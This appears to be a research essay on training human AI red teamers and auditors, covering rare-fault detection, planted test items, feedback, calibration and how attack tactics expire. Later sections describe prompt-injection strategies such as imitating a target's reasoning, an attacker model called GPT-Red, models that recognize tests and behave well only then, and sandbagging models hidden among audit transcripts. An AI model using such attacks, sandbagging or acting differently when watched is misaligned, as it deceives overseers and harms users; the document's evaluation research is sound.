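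*When experience does not promote expertise*, which tested security professionals on rare fake IDs, likewise advises against using feedback to remedy the low-prevalence effect. It adds that feedback on every decision would be impossible in real security work, because nobody would need a human screener if the truth about each ID were already known.

People who get no feedback can drift the other way. In one kind of experiment, they sort dots that range from clearly blue to clearly purple. When blue dots become rare, people start to call some purple dots blue. Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept change. People seem to notice that they have hardly said "blue" lately and stretch the category.

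This drift seems to be weaker when people look for a definite object. In *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022), online volunteers judged pictures of skin lesions. Rarity made them stricter when they received feedback and slightly more lenient when they didn't, though the shift towards leniency could have been due to chance. Several other visual search studies found that withholding feedback removed the strictness without reversing it.

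Testers may be more vulnerable to the drift than these volunteers, because "manipulative" and "harmful" are at least as vague as "blue". A red teamer who used to see threats every day might start to report mild rudeness once the threats disappear. The team's failure count could then stay the same while the model improved.

### Planted items in the laboratory

If people miss faults because faults are rare, a manager can plant more of them. Chen and Howe describe an early test in which Wolfe's group had people screen 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which contained a target. The researchers interrupted this work with ten short bursts of 40 images, half with targets, and gave feedback during the bursts. People then missed no greater a share of the rare targets than they did when targets were common. But they raised more false alarms, so their sensitivity stayed about the same. Later studies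 of cytologists and baggage screeners found that such bursts did improve sensitivity.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how planted items work. In the first, 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. They completed 250 ordinary trials without feedback, 10% of which contained a T. The researchers added 50 trials with feedback, either in a single block in which half had a T or scattered through the session, each with a T. Both methods raised the hit rate on ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

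In the second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how many of the planted items contained each letter. Planting helped most with a letter when every planted item contained it, and didn't help at all when none did.

The third experiment tracked the eyes of 32 students. Planted items raised the hit rate from 68% to 76%. The students didn't examine more shapes before giving up, but they looked first at shapes resembling the letter the researchers planted more often. They failed to look at the target in 12.5% of the trials that had one, down from 17.8%. The rate at which they looked straight at a target and still missed it didn't change significantly.

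The fourth experiment tested whether planted items work because of the feedback. Half of the 81 students got feedback on the planted items, while the others couldn't tell those items from ordinary trials. Across both groups, the hit rate for the more frequently planted letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, and the students without feedback also improved on that letter. Planted items therefore seem to work mainly by making targets appear more common.

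Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, partly because the students who received it had a higher hit rate overall. That difference isn't strong support, because the feedback group's advantage was not reliably larger in the block with planted items than in the block without them. A better reason is that people who overlook a planted item learn nothing from it unless someone points it out.

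Chen and Howe got less encouraging results when they compared planted items with a second reader. One of their systems imitated Australian breast screening, where two people read each image and a third settles disagreements. In the other, only one person read each image at first, which halved the reading, and planted images filled the time saved. The planted images raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Reviewers then checked the results under both systems.

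In the first experiment, the targets were letters, and there was only weak evidence that planting improved sensitivity. In the second, they were fuzzy discs that looked more like tumors and were easy to confuse with the background. Planting probably raised the hit rate, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity didn't improve. Chen and Howe concluded that the method wasn't worth testing in a clinic.

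The studies were small, with only 14 initial readers in each, nearly all of whom read under both systems. The two systems also had different rules for confirming an alarm, which may have affected the false-alarm rates. Still, these results can plausibly be reconciled with those of Becker and colleagues. People who look directly at a T can usually recognize it, so the hard part is looking in the right place, and planted items help with that. A fuzzy disc is hard to identify even when people look straight at it, so planted items may only make them readier to say yes.

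Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested the idea in live work on a platform where people label medical images. They kept the share of cancerous blood cells in the unlabeled images at 20% and changed only the known-answer images that came with feedback, either 20% or 50% of which showed cancerous cells. People who got the 50% mix missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabeled images. This is good evidence that the choice of known-answer cases affects people's ordinary decisions, although failures in AI testing may be much rarer than one in five.

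Epping and colleagues also show that a majority vote can make the problem worse. In an experiment where 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, individual students missed 51% of the cancerous cells, and majority votes of seven students missed even more. If each of seven testers independently has a 30% chance of catching a fault, a majority will catch it only about 13% of the time.

A team could instead ask for a second look whenever two of the seven report a fault. If each tester also wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs, this rule would catch 67% of faults and wrongly flag about 4% of sound outputs. Testers who share habits will do worse.

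### Threat image projection

Airports have used planted items in live work for many years. While a screener examines passengers' bags, a system called threat image projection adds an image of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item from a library to between 1% and 4% of the X-rays. The screener presses a button if they suspect a threat. According to Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, the screener then sees a message saying whether the X-ray contained a planted image. If it contained one and they didn't respond in time, they see a message saying that they missed it.

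When the screener finds a planted threat, they examine the X-ray again without it, since the bag might also contain a real threat. If they flag something the software didn't plant, staff inspect the bag. The software records each planted threat as a hit or a miss. Under European Union rules, a screener whose hit rate is too low must take more training and pass a test before returning to work.

The evidence that this improves detection of real threats is limited. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. But airports that adopt such a system may differ in other ways, such as how they train people. Targets that appear in 3% of images are also rare enough to cause a strong low-prevalence effect. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements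 to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, point out that screeners also look for other prohibited items, so they find something more often than they would if they looked only for weapons.

The evidence on scoring is better. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analyzed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years, to find out how many it takes to measure screeners' performance reliably. Reliability here means the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck.

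About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average hit rate was below 90%. That is enough for comparing groups, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone's job. The formula for a test k times as long is

new reliability = k × old reliability / [1 + (k − 1) × old reliability].

If 100 images give 0.7, then 200 give about 0.82, and it takes almost 390 to reach 0.9. At this airport, the number needed rose over the years because screeners were finding nearly all the planted images, which made it harder to tell good screeners from excellent ones. The screeners may have become more skilled or just learned to recognize the images.

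Scores on planted images do predict how well screeners catch physical items. Over the same period, the airport ran almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through security in their baggage. Screeners caught the items in 79% of the tests. A screener whose hit rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% better odds of passing a covert test. For a typical screener, that would mean catching about 85% instead of 79%.

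But hit rates were higher on planted images than in covert tests, perhaps because some planted images look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images. The screeners considered 34% unrealistic, either because the threat seemed to pass through another object or because they thought no terrorist would have put it there. The share was 65% when the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray, such as shoes and keys, and 8% when it had added the threat to a bag.

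The airport's scores also leave out false alarms. They measure only hit rates, so a screener could raise their score by rejecting more bags. The software recorded how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, but many of those rejections were correct because the bag contained a bottle of water or a laptop that the passenger should have taken out.

### Planting faults in transcripts

Nearly all this evidence comes from people who searched pictures. None of the experiments planted faults in AI model transcripts, so any advice to people who read them is an inference.

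Research on email suggests people face a similar trade-off with text. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, participants threw away 66% of phishing emails but also 22% of genuine ones. Those who were better at catching phishing tended to be worse at keeping genuine mail (r = −0.29), as we'd expect if they differed partly in criterion. If 10 of 1,000 emails were phishing, someone with these average rates would throw away about 7 of them and 218 genuine messages.

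A red team should plant every kind of fault it wants testers to find, because the students who saw only planted Ts got no better at finding Os. If all the planted transcripts contain instructions for weapons, testers may learn to scan for chemistry and get no better at noticing a model that quietly encourages someone's delusions. Real failures from earlier models would probably be the best items to plant.

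The planted passage also has to fit the conversation around it, because a dangerous answer in the middle of a chat about gardening is too easy to spot. The team should regularly replace the planted transcripts that every tester catches, because testers may have started to recognize them.

How many to plant is harder to decide. The table assumes that 10 of every 1,000 ordinary outputs are faulty.

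| Planted faults per 1,000 ordinary outputs | Share of everything read that is faulty |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 30 | 4% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 240 | 20% |
| 980 | 50% |

Airports plant threats at about the rate in the second row. In the laboratory experiments with scattered items, 25% to 44% of trials contained a target, so a red team that plants 30 items per 1,000 shouldn't expect gains as large as the students'. Planting 980 per 1,000 would nearly double the amount its reviewers have to read.

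A rate of 100 planted faults per 1,000 ordinary outputs seems a reasonable start. It adds a tenth to the work and would give each tester a score with a reliability of about 0.7 after 1,000 ordinary outputs, if testers differ from each other as much as the screeners did. At 30 per 1,000, a tester who reads 500 outputs a week would need nearly seven weeks to see 100 planted faults.

A separate test could fill some of the gap. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker (2017) had 141 students search for a letter that was present 50% of the time in one block and 10% of the time in another. Their scores in the two blocks correlated at 0.67. A short test with many faults should therefore help predict who will do well when faults are rare, but it can't show whether someone is still paying attention later, during live work.

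The harm from false alarms depends heavily on the base rate of faults. Suppose planted items make Tester B (50% hits, 4.6% false alarms) as ready to report faults as Tester A.

| | Extra faults caught per 1,000 outputs | Extra false alarms | False alarms per extra fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of outputs faulty | 60 | 123 | 2 |
| 1% of outputs faulty | 3 | 152 | 51 |

If it takes five minutes to check an alarm, finding each extra fault in the bottom row takes more than four hours. That is time well spent on a working recipe for a nerve agent, but far too long for a swear word. A team could therefore plant mostly severe faults, and set a written standard for trivial ones so that testers don't become suspicious of everything.

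Red teams can measure false alarms more easily than airports can. When nearly all ordinary outputs are sound, a team can estimate its false-alarm rate by dividing the number of reports that reviewers reject by the number of ordinary outputs read. The team should report this rate alongside its hit rate on planted faults.

The team should tell testers right away when they miss a planted fault. It may be better to give them the results for ordinary outputs in a periodic summary, so that they don't get hundreds of confirmations that nothing was wrong. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect of summaries on the criterion, but all the data on summaries came from a single publication. The team doesn't have to keep the planting secret. Chen and Howe told their participants about it, and the criterion still shifted.

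Testers may start looking only for planted faults. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who meets threats only through the projection system may assume that a bag is safe once the software says it planted nothing. A tester who reports a strange transcript and learns that it wasn't planted could likewise assume that it is harmless. Someone should therefore investigate every such report. The team must also remove the planted transcripts before it counts the model's failures.

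Auditors see too few models for anyone to plant faulty ones in their ordinary work, but many auditors read transcripts. A developer could hide five conversations with a model known to sabotage its work among the 2,000 or so that an automated agent collects, then see how many the auditor finds. Five conversations would give only a rough estimate of the auditor's hit rate. The developer should add them before any software ranks or summarizes the conversations, so that the exercise tests the whole process.

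## Explanation, coaching and learning how confident to be

A tester who hears only that they missed a planted fault gets outcome feedback, and learns that their judgment was wrong but not what they should have noticed. Explanatory feedback includes what they should have noticed, but it takes more time because someone who understands the fault has to explain it. No published experiment seems to have compared the two on AI testers, so the evidence comes from medicine and financial auditing.

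### A verdict or a reason

In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023) recruited 125 medical interns in the Netherlands to diagnose 20 chest X-rays. For each X-ray, the interns chose between "no abnormality" and four conditions, such as a tumor. After each answer, one group got no feedback, another learned only whether the answer was right, and a third saw the correct diagnosis with an explanation of how to recognize it. The interns then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback, and 116 of the 125 interns finished.

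The interns who had received no feedback diagnosed 49% of the new X-rays correctly, while those who had received verdicts got 65% right and those who had received explanations got 68% right. Both kinds of feedback clearly helped, but the difference between them could easily have been due to chance. Staal and colleagues had expected only the explanations to improve the interns' diagnoses. The interns were tested immediately after practising, so explanations may have an advantage that takes longer to appear.

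An experiment on financial auditing suggests why a verdict was enough for the interns. Bonner and Walker (1994), in *The Effects of Instruction and Experience on the Acquisition of Auditing Knowledge*, studied how people learn ratio analysis. In this method, an auditor compares figures such as a company's profit per dollar of sales with what they expected, and works out which error in the accounts could explain a difference. Bonner and Walker taught some people "how-to rules" and others "understanding rules", and also varied the practice and feedback.

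| Training | Did people gain knowledge? |
|---|---|
| Instruction without practice | No |
| Instruction, then practice without feedback | No |
| How-to rules, then practice with outcome feedback | No |
| Understanding rules, then practice with outcome feedback | Yes |
| Any instruction, plus practice with explanatory feedback | Yes |

Being told just "right" or "wrong" helped people learn only if they understood enough to work out what it meant. The interns had been studying medicine for more than four years on average, so when they heard that "tumor" was wrong, they could look at the image again and consider what else might cast such a shadow.

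Suppose a trainee grader learns to flag any answer that gives quantities and temperatures. If they hear only that flagging a useless recipe was a false alarm, they can't tell why they were wrong. A trainee who has learned that instructions are dangerous when a reader could follow them to a working result has a reason to check the recipe for a missing step. Red teams that can't explain every verdict should therefore put more effort into teaching the reasons for their standards before practice begins.

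Bonner and Walker note that explanations also take up experienced people's time, and that under time pressure they may be inaccurate or never be given. Having learners explain their own judgments takes less of their time. *Knowledge Acquisition in Auditing* (2001) describes an experiment in which novice auditors learned to assess real estate valuations. Explaining why a valuation seemed reasonable and receiving explanatory feedback each helped them learn, and the two together helped more than either alone.

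### Feedback that lowers performance

Feedback can also do harm. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 comparisons between people who received feedback and people who didn't, based on 23,663 observations. On average, feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations, which would put the typical person who received it ahead of about 66% of those who didn't. But in more than a third of the comparisons, feedback made performance worse.

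Whether the feedback was praise or criticism didn't explain the difference. Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback works less well the more it draws people's attention from the task to themselves. "You read the last part of the transcript too quickly" directs a tester to the transcript, while "You're falling behind the rest of the team" makes them think about their position in the team, as might "You're our best red teamer". The theory came after most of the data, and the comparisons covered many kinds of work, so it is only a plausible guide to talking to testers.

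A more practical test comes from audit and feedback in medicine, where someone measures what health professionals did over some period, compares it with a standard and shows them the result. The Cochrane review *Audit and feedback* (2026) covers 292 randomized trials. In the trials that compared audit and feedback with no such program, the share of cases in which professionals followed the standard rose by an average of 6.2 percentage points (95% interval 4.1 to 8.2). The median improvement was only 2.7 points, and a quarter of the results showed no improvement or a decline.

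The effects were larger when people saw their own results instead of their team's, when someone they knew and respected was involved, and when they received a specific plan for improvement. Comparing people with the best performers was also linked to larger effects, but comparing them with the average was not. These findings mostly come from comparing different trials, so other differences between the trials may explain them. For example, the reviewers were surprised to find smaller effects in trials that gave feedback repeatedly, but this doesn't show that a red team should give feedback only once.

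Most of the trials were about prescribing or ordering tests, where a doctor may know the recommendation but fail to follow it. The closest equivalent for testers is a good habit they keep neglecting, such as repeating a failed attack or recording what they tried. The trials provide less evidence on whether feedback can teach someone to notice a fault they would otherwise overlook.

A red team that copies this approach should show each tester their hit rate and false-alarm rate next to those of its best testers.

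### Teaching what experts can't put into words

Coaches can explain only what they know they are doing. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. When researchers asked how, the nurses couldn't say. The researchers then asked about particular infants and found a range of cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

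The researchers used cognitive task analysis, a set of interview methods for finding out which cues and strategies skilled people rely on. For example, Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used such interviews to study how nurses detect necrotizing enterocolitis, a disease that destroys part of the bowel in low-birth-weight infants and kills 20% to 40% of those who get it. Early signs, such as a slightly swollen belly, are easy to mistake for an immature digestive system.

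Militello's team interviewed 14 nurses whom managers had named as experts and 5 with less experience, for one and a half to two hours each. Each nurse first described a case in which they had correctly suspected the disease. The interviewers drew a timeline and asked what the nurse had noticed, suspected and done at each point. They then asked for a case in which the nurse had wrongly suspected the disease, and one in which the nurse had missed it or mistaken it for something else.

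The researchers divided the stories at each point where the nurse's assessment had changed, which gave them 117 segments. They recorded which cues the nurse had mentioned in each segment and how worried the nurse had been. Textbooks often listed the signs of the disease without distinguishing early ones from late ones, but the interviews produced an order:

- After one or two early signs in the digestive system, an experienced nurse starts to suspect the disease and looks for more signs.
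- If two or more of these signs appear together with signs of infection, such as a change in the infant's color or activity, the nurse will usually alert a doctor or the charge nurse.
- Any late sign, such as a hard or discolored abdomen, means that the infant needs a doctor immediately.

The nurses also judged each sign against what was normal for that infant, and checked the chart for an innocent explanation.

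These rules are far easier to teach than "develop a feel for it", but the interviews don't show how accurate they are. Nearly all the early signs also appear at some point in infants without the disease, so researchers would need to know how often those infants show the same combinations to calculate a false-alarm rate. Militello was surprised to find few differences between the experts and the less experienced nurses. She suggests that two years may be long enough to learn the strategies, but the interviews may also have missed whatever made the experts better.

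Other researchers confirmed the infection cues with nurses at a second hospital and built a training program for new nurses from them. Kahneman and Klein report that the program has spread widely, but that isn't evidence that its graduates detect more infections. Militello (2026) describes training, also based on such interviews, for recognizing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She also helped develop a simpler version of the interview method for people who haven't studied cognitive psychology, so a red team might be able to use it without hiring a psychologist.

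An interviewer could ask red teamers the same three questions about suspicious model behavior. An hour of these questions might have revealed what testers had noticed when they thought GPT-4o felt slightly off. The interviewer could start with the notes Ahmad and colleagues already request from OpenAI's red teamers on how they rated each risk, though the nurses' experience suggests that people leave out important cues when simply asked for their reasons. Watching testers at work might reveal more. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* relied on interviews but acknowledges that observation could uncover tacit parts of the work.

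The team should treat any cues it finds as hypotheses. Hogarth's typhoid doctor could have described his method in a long interview, and students who copied it would have spread typhoid too. The team can test the cues by teaching them to half of its trainees and comparing how well both halves judge unfamiliar cases with known answers.

### Coaching in AI red teams

AI red teams have published very little about how experienced members train new ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Microsoft's team counts the importance of the human element among its eight main lessons. That lesson comes from the team's own experience and doesn't show which kinds of training work.

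Written instructions are better documented. Feffer and colleagues found that instructions for human red teamers typically begin with the objective, may suggest strategies and topics, and often state what the red teamers must not do. These instructions are useful for starting an exercise, but Bonner and Walker's results suggest that people don't learn much from instructions unless someone also tells them how their attempts turned out.

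*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse et al., 2025) makes the clearest proposal for debriefs, though it is mainly about red teamers' mental health. It suggests that red teamers meet to discuss interesting strategies and weaknesses, and how it felt to use them successfully. Pendse et al. identify two obstacles: many red teamers work remotely or don't belong to a team, and confidentiality agreements usually cover what they find. They would like people from different companies to share methods at professional events, as far as those agreements allow. They don't test whether debriefs improve judgment.

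In *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (2026), Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues describe a workshop they organized to plan better support for red teamers. Possible projects included libraries of scenarios and methods for aligning automated testing with human expertise. Researchers were still discussing such basic tools in 2026, a sign of how new the field is.

There seems to be no published evidence on pairing new testers with experienced ones. Pairing would probably help newcomers choose where to look, because they would see which ideas their partner abandons as well as which succeed. It could be harmful when the two judge the same output, since the newcomer may just defer to their partner. Both should write down a verdict and a reason before they talk. If they then disagree, the experienced tester can explain the newcomer's specific mistake or may discover one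 of their own.

### Confidence on hard cases

Testers also need to learn how far to trust their own verdicts. Staal and colleagues asked the interns to rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 10. The table shows these ratings as percentages.

| | No feedback | Verdicts | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 57% | 64% | 64% |
| Average accuracy | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| R² between confidence and accuracy | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

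R² measures how closely two quantities vary together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The figures suggest that feedback, especially with explanations, made interns' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. But with only about 40 interns in each group, the difference between 0.05 and 0.19 could easily be due to chance. R² is also an incomplete measure of calibration, because it would be 1 even if every intern's confidence were exactly 30 percentage points too high.

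The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 8 points without feedback, 4 with explanations and 1 with verdicts. The gap may have been smaller with feedback only because the interns became more accurate. Someone who always claims to be about 60% sure will look better calibrated when their accuracy rises from 49% to 65%, even if they have learned nothing about their own limits. Staal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from a real improvement in self-assessment.

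The problem is clearer in difficult cases, where accuracy falls much more than confidence. The interns' accuracy was 65% on easy X-rays and 40% on difficult ones, but their confidence fell only from 63% to 54%. Feedback made no difference to R² on the difficult X-rays, though the test included only two. Meyer and colleagues (2013) found a much larger gap among 118 practicing physicians. They correctly diagnosed 55% of the easier cases and 6% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10.

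Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether feedback would help with hard cases. They gave 69 residents in general practice 12 written cases and showed half of them the correct diagnosis after each one. Both groups scored about 42%. Feedback didn't improve calibration overall, and it seems to have made the residents' confidence less informative.

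| | Confidence when right (1–9) | Confidence when wrong (1–9) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 6.5 | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| Correct diagnosis shown | 5.9 | 5.1 | 0.8 |

The residents who saw their mistakes became less confident in their correct diagnoses, but hardly less confident in their wrong ones. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that seeing their mistakes made the residents more cautious in general. The pattern comes from an unplanned analysis, so it needs confirmation.

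An earlier experiment found that the same kind of feedback improved calibration on easy cases. Kuhn and colleagues point out that people in that experiment may simply have noticed that they were usually right and reported high confidence every time. Doing so would make them well calibrated on easy cases but overconfident on hard ones.

A red team that trains people on difficult transcripts could have the same problem. After a run of misses, a trainee may start to doubt their good findings as well as their bad ones. Kuhn and colleagues think feedback on how someone reached a diagnosis might work better, because it could teach them which signs to use when judging their own performance. Experienced doctors, for example, may take it as a warning when they notice themselves slowing down. A coach could ask a trainee when they first felt unsure and whether their later mistakes can be traced back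 to that point.

### Predictions with scores

People can directly practice stating how confident they are. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people make 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after each session. People became much better calibrated, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over partly to some related tasks but not at all to two others.

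Forecasting tournaments provide evidence from more realistic questions. Over four years in the 2010s, the US intelligence community sponsored tournaments in which volunteers estimated the probability of world events and were graded by Brier score. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Tetlock and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved these scores by 6% to 11% compared with a control group. Among other things, the training taught people to start with how often similar events had happened before. Practice also helped. Few courses achieve as much in an hour, though the gain is modest and would move a score of 0.20 only to about 0.18 or 0.19.

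Red teamers can easily set up something similar. Before each attempt, they write down the probability that it will succeed. After 200 attempts, a red teamer's record might look like this:

| Stated chance of success | Attempts | Successes | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 120 | 6 | 5% |
| 30% | 60 | 9 | 15% |
| 60% | 20 | 8 | 40% |

This red teamer is good at telling promising attempts from unpromising ones but is consistently overconfident. Their Brier score is 0.103. Someone who gave every attempt the overall success rate of 11.5% would score 0.102, so overconfidence has cancelled the benefit of the red teamer's knowledge. If the red teamer had said 5%, 15% and 40% instead, they would have scored 0.091.

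The record also shows where explanations would be most useful. If a red teamer was 90% sure that an output was harmless and a specialist rules that it was dangerous, the case deserves half an hour of discussion, but it probably doesn't if the red teamer was only 55% sure. A team could use a rule like this to save its specialists' time for the mistakes that people are least likely to correct by themselves.

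Auditors assess too few models to learn much from scores on their overall verdicts, as the five credences in the sandbagging game illustrate. But one audit contains many smaller tests. Predicting the result of each, such as how many of 40 tasks the model will complete, would give an auditor dozens of scored predictions per model. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's results are a reason for caution, because an auditor who predicts test results well may still be badly calibrated about faults that none of the tests can reveal.

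### No failures in 300 trials

A statistical rule can help with some clean results. Suppose testers check 300 randomly chosen conversations and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with this result, we set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

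When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. For 300 conversations, it gives an upper limit of about 1% at 95% confidence. If the true rate were above 1%, there would have been less than a 5% chance of such a clean result. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance the rate is below 1%, because that chance also depends on what we had reason to believe before the test.

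A limit of 1% may not be very reassuring, because a system that handles a million conversations a day could still fail in 10,000 of them. To lower the limit to one in a million, testers would need to check about three million random conversations without finding a failure.

The rule also holds only if testers recognize every failure they see. If their hit rate is H, the limit becomes 3/(n × H). After 300 conversations, the limit is 1.25% if testers catch 80% of failures and about 3.3% if they catch 30%. Since people miss more failures when failures are rare, a team should estimate H from faults planted in ordinary work rather than from a training set in which half the cases are faulty.

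The rule doesn't apply to 300 failed attacks, because red teamers choose attacks they think might work, and often ones that have worked before, rather than choosing at random. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice whenever users mention a certain illness, which they do in 2% of conversations. The chance that the illness wouldn't come up in 300 random conversations is about 0.2%. But a red teamer who makes all 300 attempts about weapons will never see the fault.

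Attacks also depend on each other. Suppose the 300 attempts consist of ten ideas with 30 variations each, and the variations on an idea all succeed or all fail. The red teamer has then made only ten independent trials, for which the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 26%. This limit applies to the share of ideas that work, and it is valid only if the ten were drawn at random from all the ideas an attacker might have, but nobody has a list of those to draw from.

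Finally, the failure rate may be the wrong thing to measure, because an attacker who finds one reliable method can use it as often as they like, even if no ordinary user would type anything similar. If a dangerous input occurs by chance in one of every ten million conversations, testers who check 300 random conversations will almost certainly miss it, but a skilled red teamer might find it in an afternoon.

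An auditor should report random tests and targeted attacks separately. The auditor can use the random tests to calculate a limit on how often the model fails in the kind of use the sample represents. For the attacks, the auditor should report what the red teamers tried, how long they spent, and how often they had found the targeted kind of fault in systems known to contain it.

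## When models change and machines do the searching

Even a carefully measured hit rate goes out of date, because developers train new models to resist the attacks that worked on old ones. Developers have also begun to hand much of the searching to AI systems, which gives people less practice at it. Testers may therefore have to keep learning new cues with less experience to learn from.

### How a cue expires

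A red teamer notices that a certain kind of attack often gets past a model and reports it. The developer collects attacks of that kind and trains the next model on them, rewarding it for ignoring the attack and finishing the user's task. When the red teamer tries the same kind of attack on the new model, the attack almost always fails.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an AI model of the same name that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. An early version found a class of attacks that imitate the target's reasoning. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained to resist GPT-Red's attacks.

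People had also been using this general approach. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks from the late-2025 injection arena into 27 strategies, and imitating the model's reasoning had the highest success rate, 4.3% over almost 14,000 attempts. A participant who concluded that this was the best strategy to try first would have been right for only a few months.

Another developer's models show a similar change. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the contest, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Part of this gap arises because people had written some of the attacks against the older model and none against the newer one.

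Testing only with expired tactics can also make a model look more secure than it is. In a technical paper also called *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) reran human attacks from the 2025 contest on GPT-5.6. None worked, although the grader mistakenly counted one as a success until a person checked it. But when GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same contest's scenarios, the reported success rate was "below 4%" rather than zero.

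Cues can also mislead testers if a model recognizes that it is being tested. Suppose a model fails in 2% of ordinary conversations, but recognizes nine out of ten tests and behaves well in those. Testers will then see failures in only 0.2% of their conversations. If they check 300, they have a 55% chance of finding no failures, compared with about 0.2% if the model never recognized tests. Testers may even come to treat a certain careful style of answer as a sign of a sound model, when it shows only that the model recognized the test.

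### What might last

Particular tactics clearly become outdated. A tester's method, knowledge of harms and skepticism may stay useful for longer, but no published study seems to have followed the same testers from one generation of models to the next, so the evidence for this is indirect.

Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker model trained against unchanging targets became good mainly at attacking those targets and did worse on others. When the targets kept learning to resist, later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the target, old or new. Attackers that faced only one target also tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks, while those that faced several learned to look for each one's weakness. If people learn in a similar way, a red teamer who practices on many changing models will acquire a method that remains useful when any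 one tactic stops working. But this is an analogy between a person and a training run, so it deserves only modest weight.

Broad families of attack also seem to last longer than specific wordings. The second and third most successful strategies in the injection arena were forms of pressure and persuasion that researchers had described well before the contest. A tester who understood why pressure sometimes works could have written a new attack when last year's wording failed, instead of having to start again.

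Knowledge of harms should last longest because most of it isn't about models. A dangerous dose of a drug stays dangerous whichever model recommends it. After a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON security conference, CSET (2024) noted that software could repeat prompts and count failures but couldn't decide which kinds of failure were worth testing for. Human judges at the event worked all weekend to assess every report. AI graders have improved since then, but an organization still has to decide which harms it wants to prevent.

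The event also rewarded skepticism, because participants had to show that their input was statistically likely to produce bad outputs rather than submit a single bad output. That habit is useful with any model that may answer the same question differently each time. It also helps to check a surprising success by hand, as someone did with the apparent failure of GPT-5.6.

### GPT-Red against human red teamers

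GPT-Red learned by trial and error, much as people do. OpenAI trained it against a varied group of models that were learning to resist it at the same time. The training used about as much computing power as some of the company's largest training runs of this kind.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios in a copy of the injection arena, compared with 13% for human red teamers. Both attacked GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. However, GPT-Red and the humans did not work under equal conditions.

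GPT-Red could query GPT-5.1 repeatedly before it submitted an attack. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, a general model without GPT-Red's special training. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human red teamers when it had to write an attack without testing it, and much better when it could practice on the target first. People in the contest could also make repeated attempts, but they probably learned less from each one. GPT-Red's tool for querying a target can return a record of everything the target did, the probability the target assigned to each piece of text, and verdicts from AI graders.

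GPT-Red had also trained against OpenAI's earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5. The 464 people in the contest had varying levels of experience and divided their attempts among 13 models whose names they didn't know. The organizers added GPT-5.1 only in the second wave, and it drew fewer attempts than the others. A fairer test would give GPT-Red and a group of experts the same number of queries, the same information and a target from a developer whose models neither had practiced on.

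The meaning of the percentages is also uncertain. The announcement describes them as the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded, while the paper describes the same comparison as one of average attack success rates. The two measures can differ greatly. If each attack has a 13% chance of working, 20 independent attacks per scenario would succeed at least once in about 94% of scenarios.

Contest attacks usually had to keep the user from noticing as well as cause the harmful action. On the more robust models, only about a quarter to a half of the attacks that caused the harmful action also met this kind of requirement. The comparison with GPT-Red is fair on this point only if OpenAI's copy of the contest applied the same rule.

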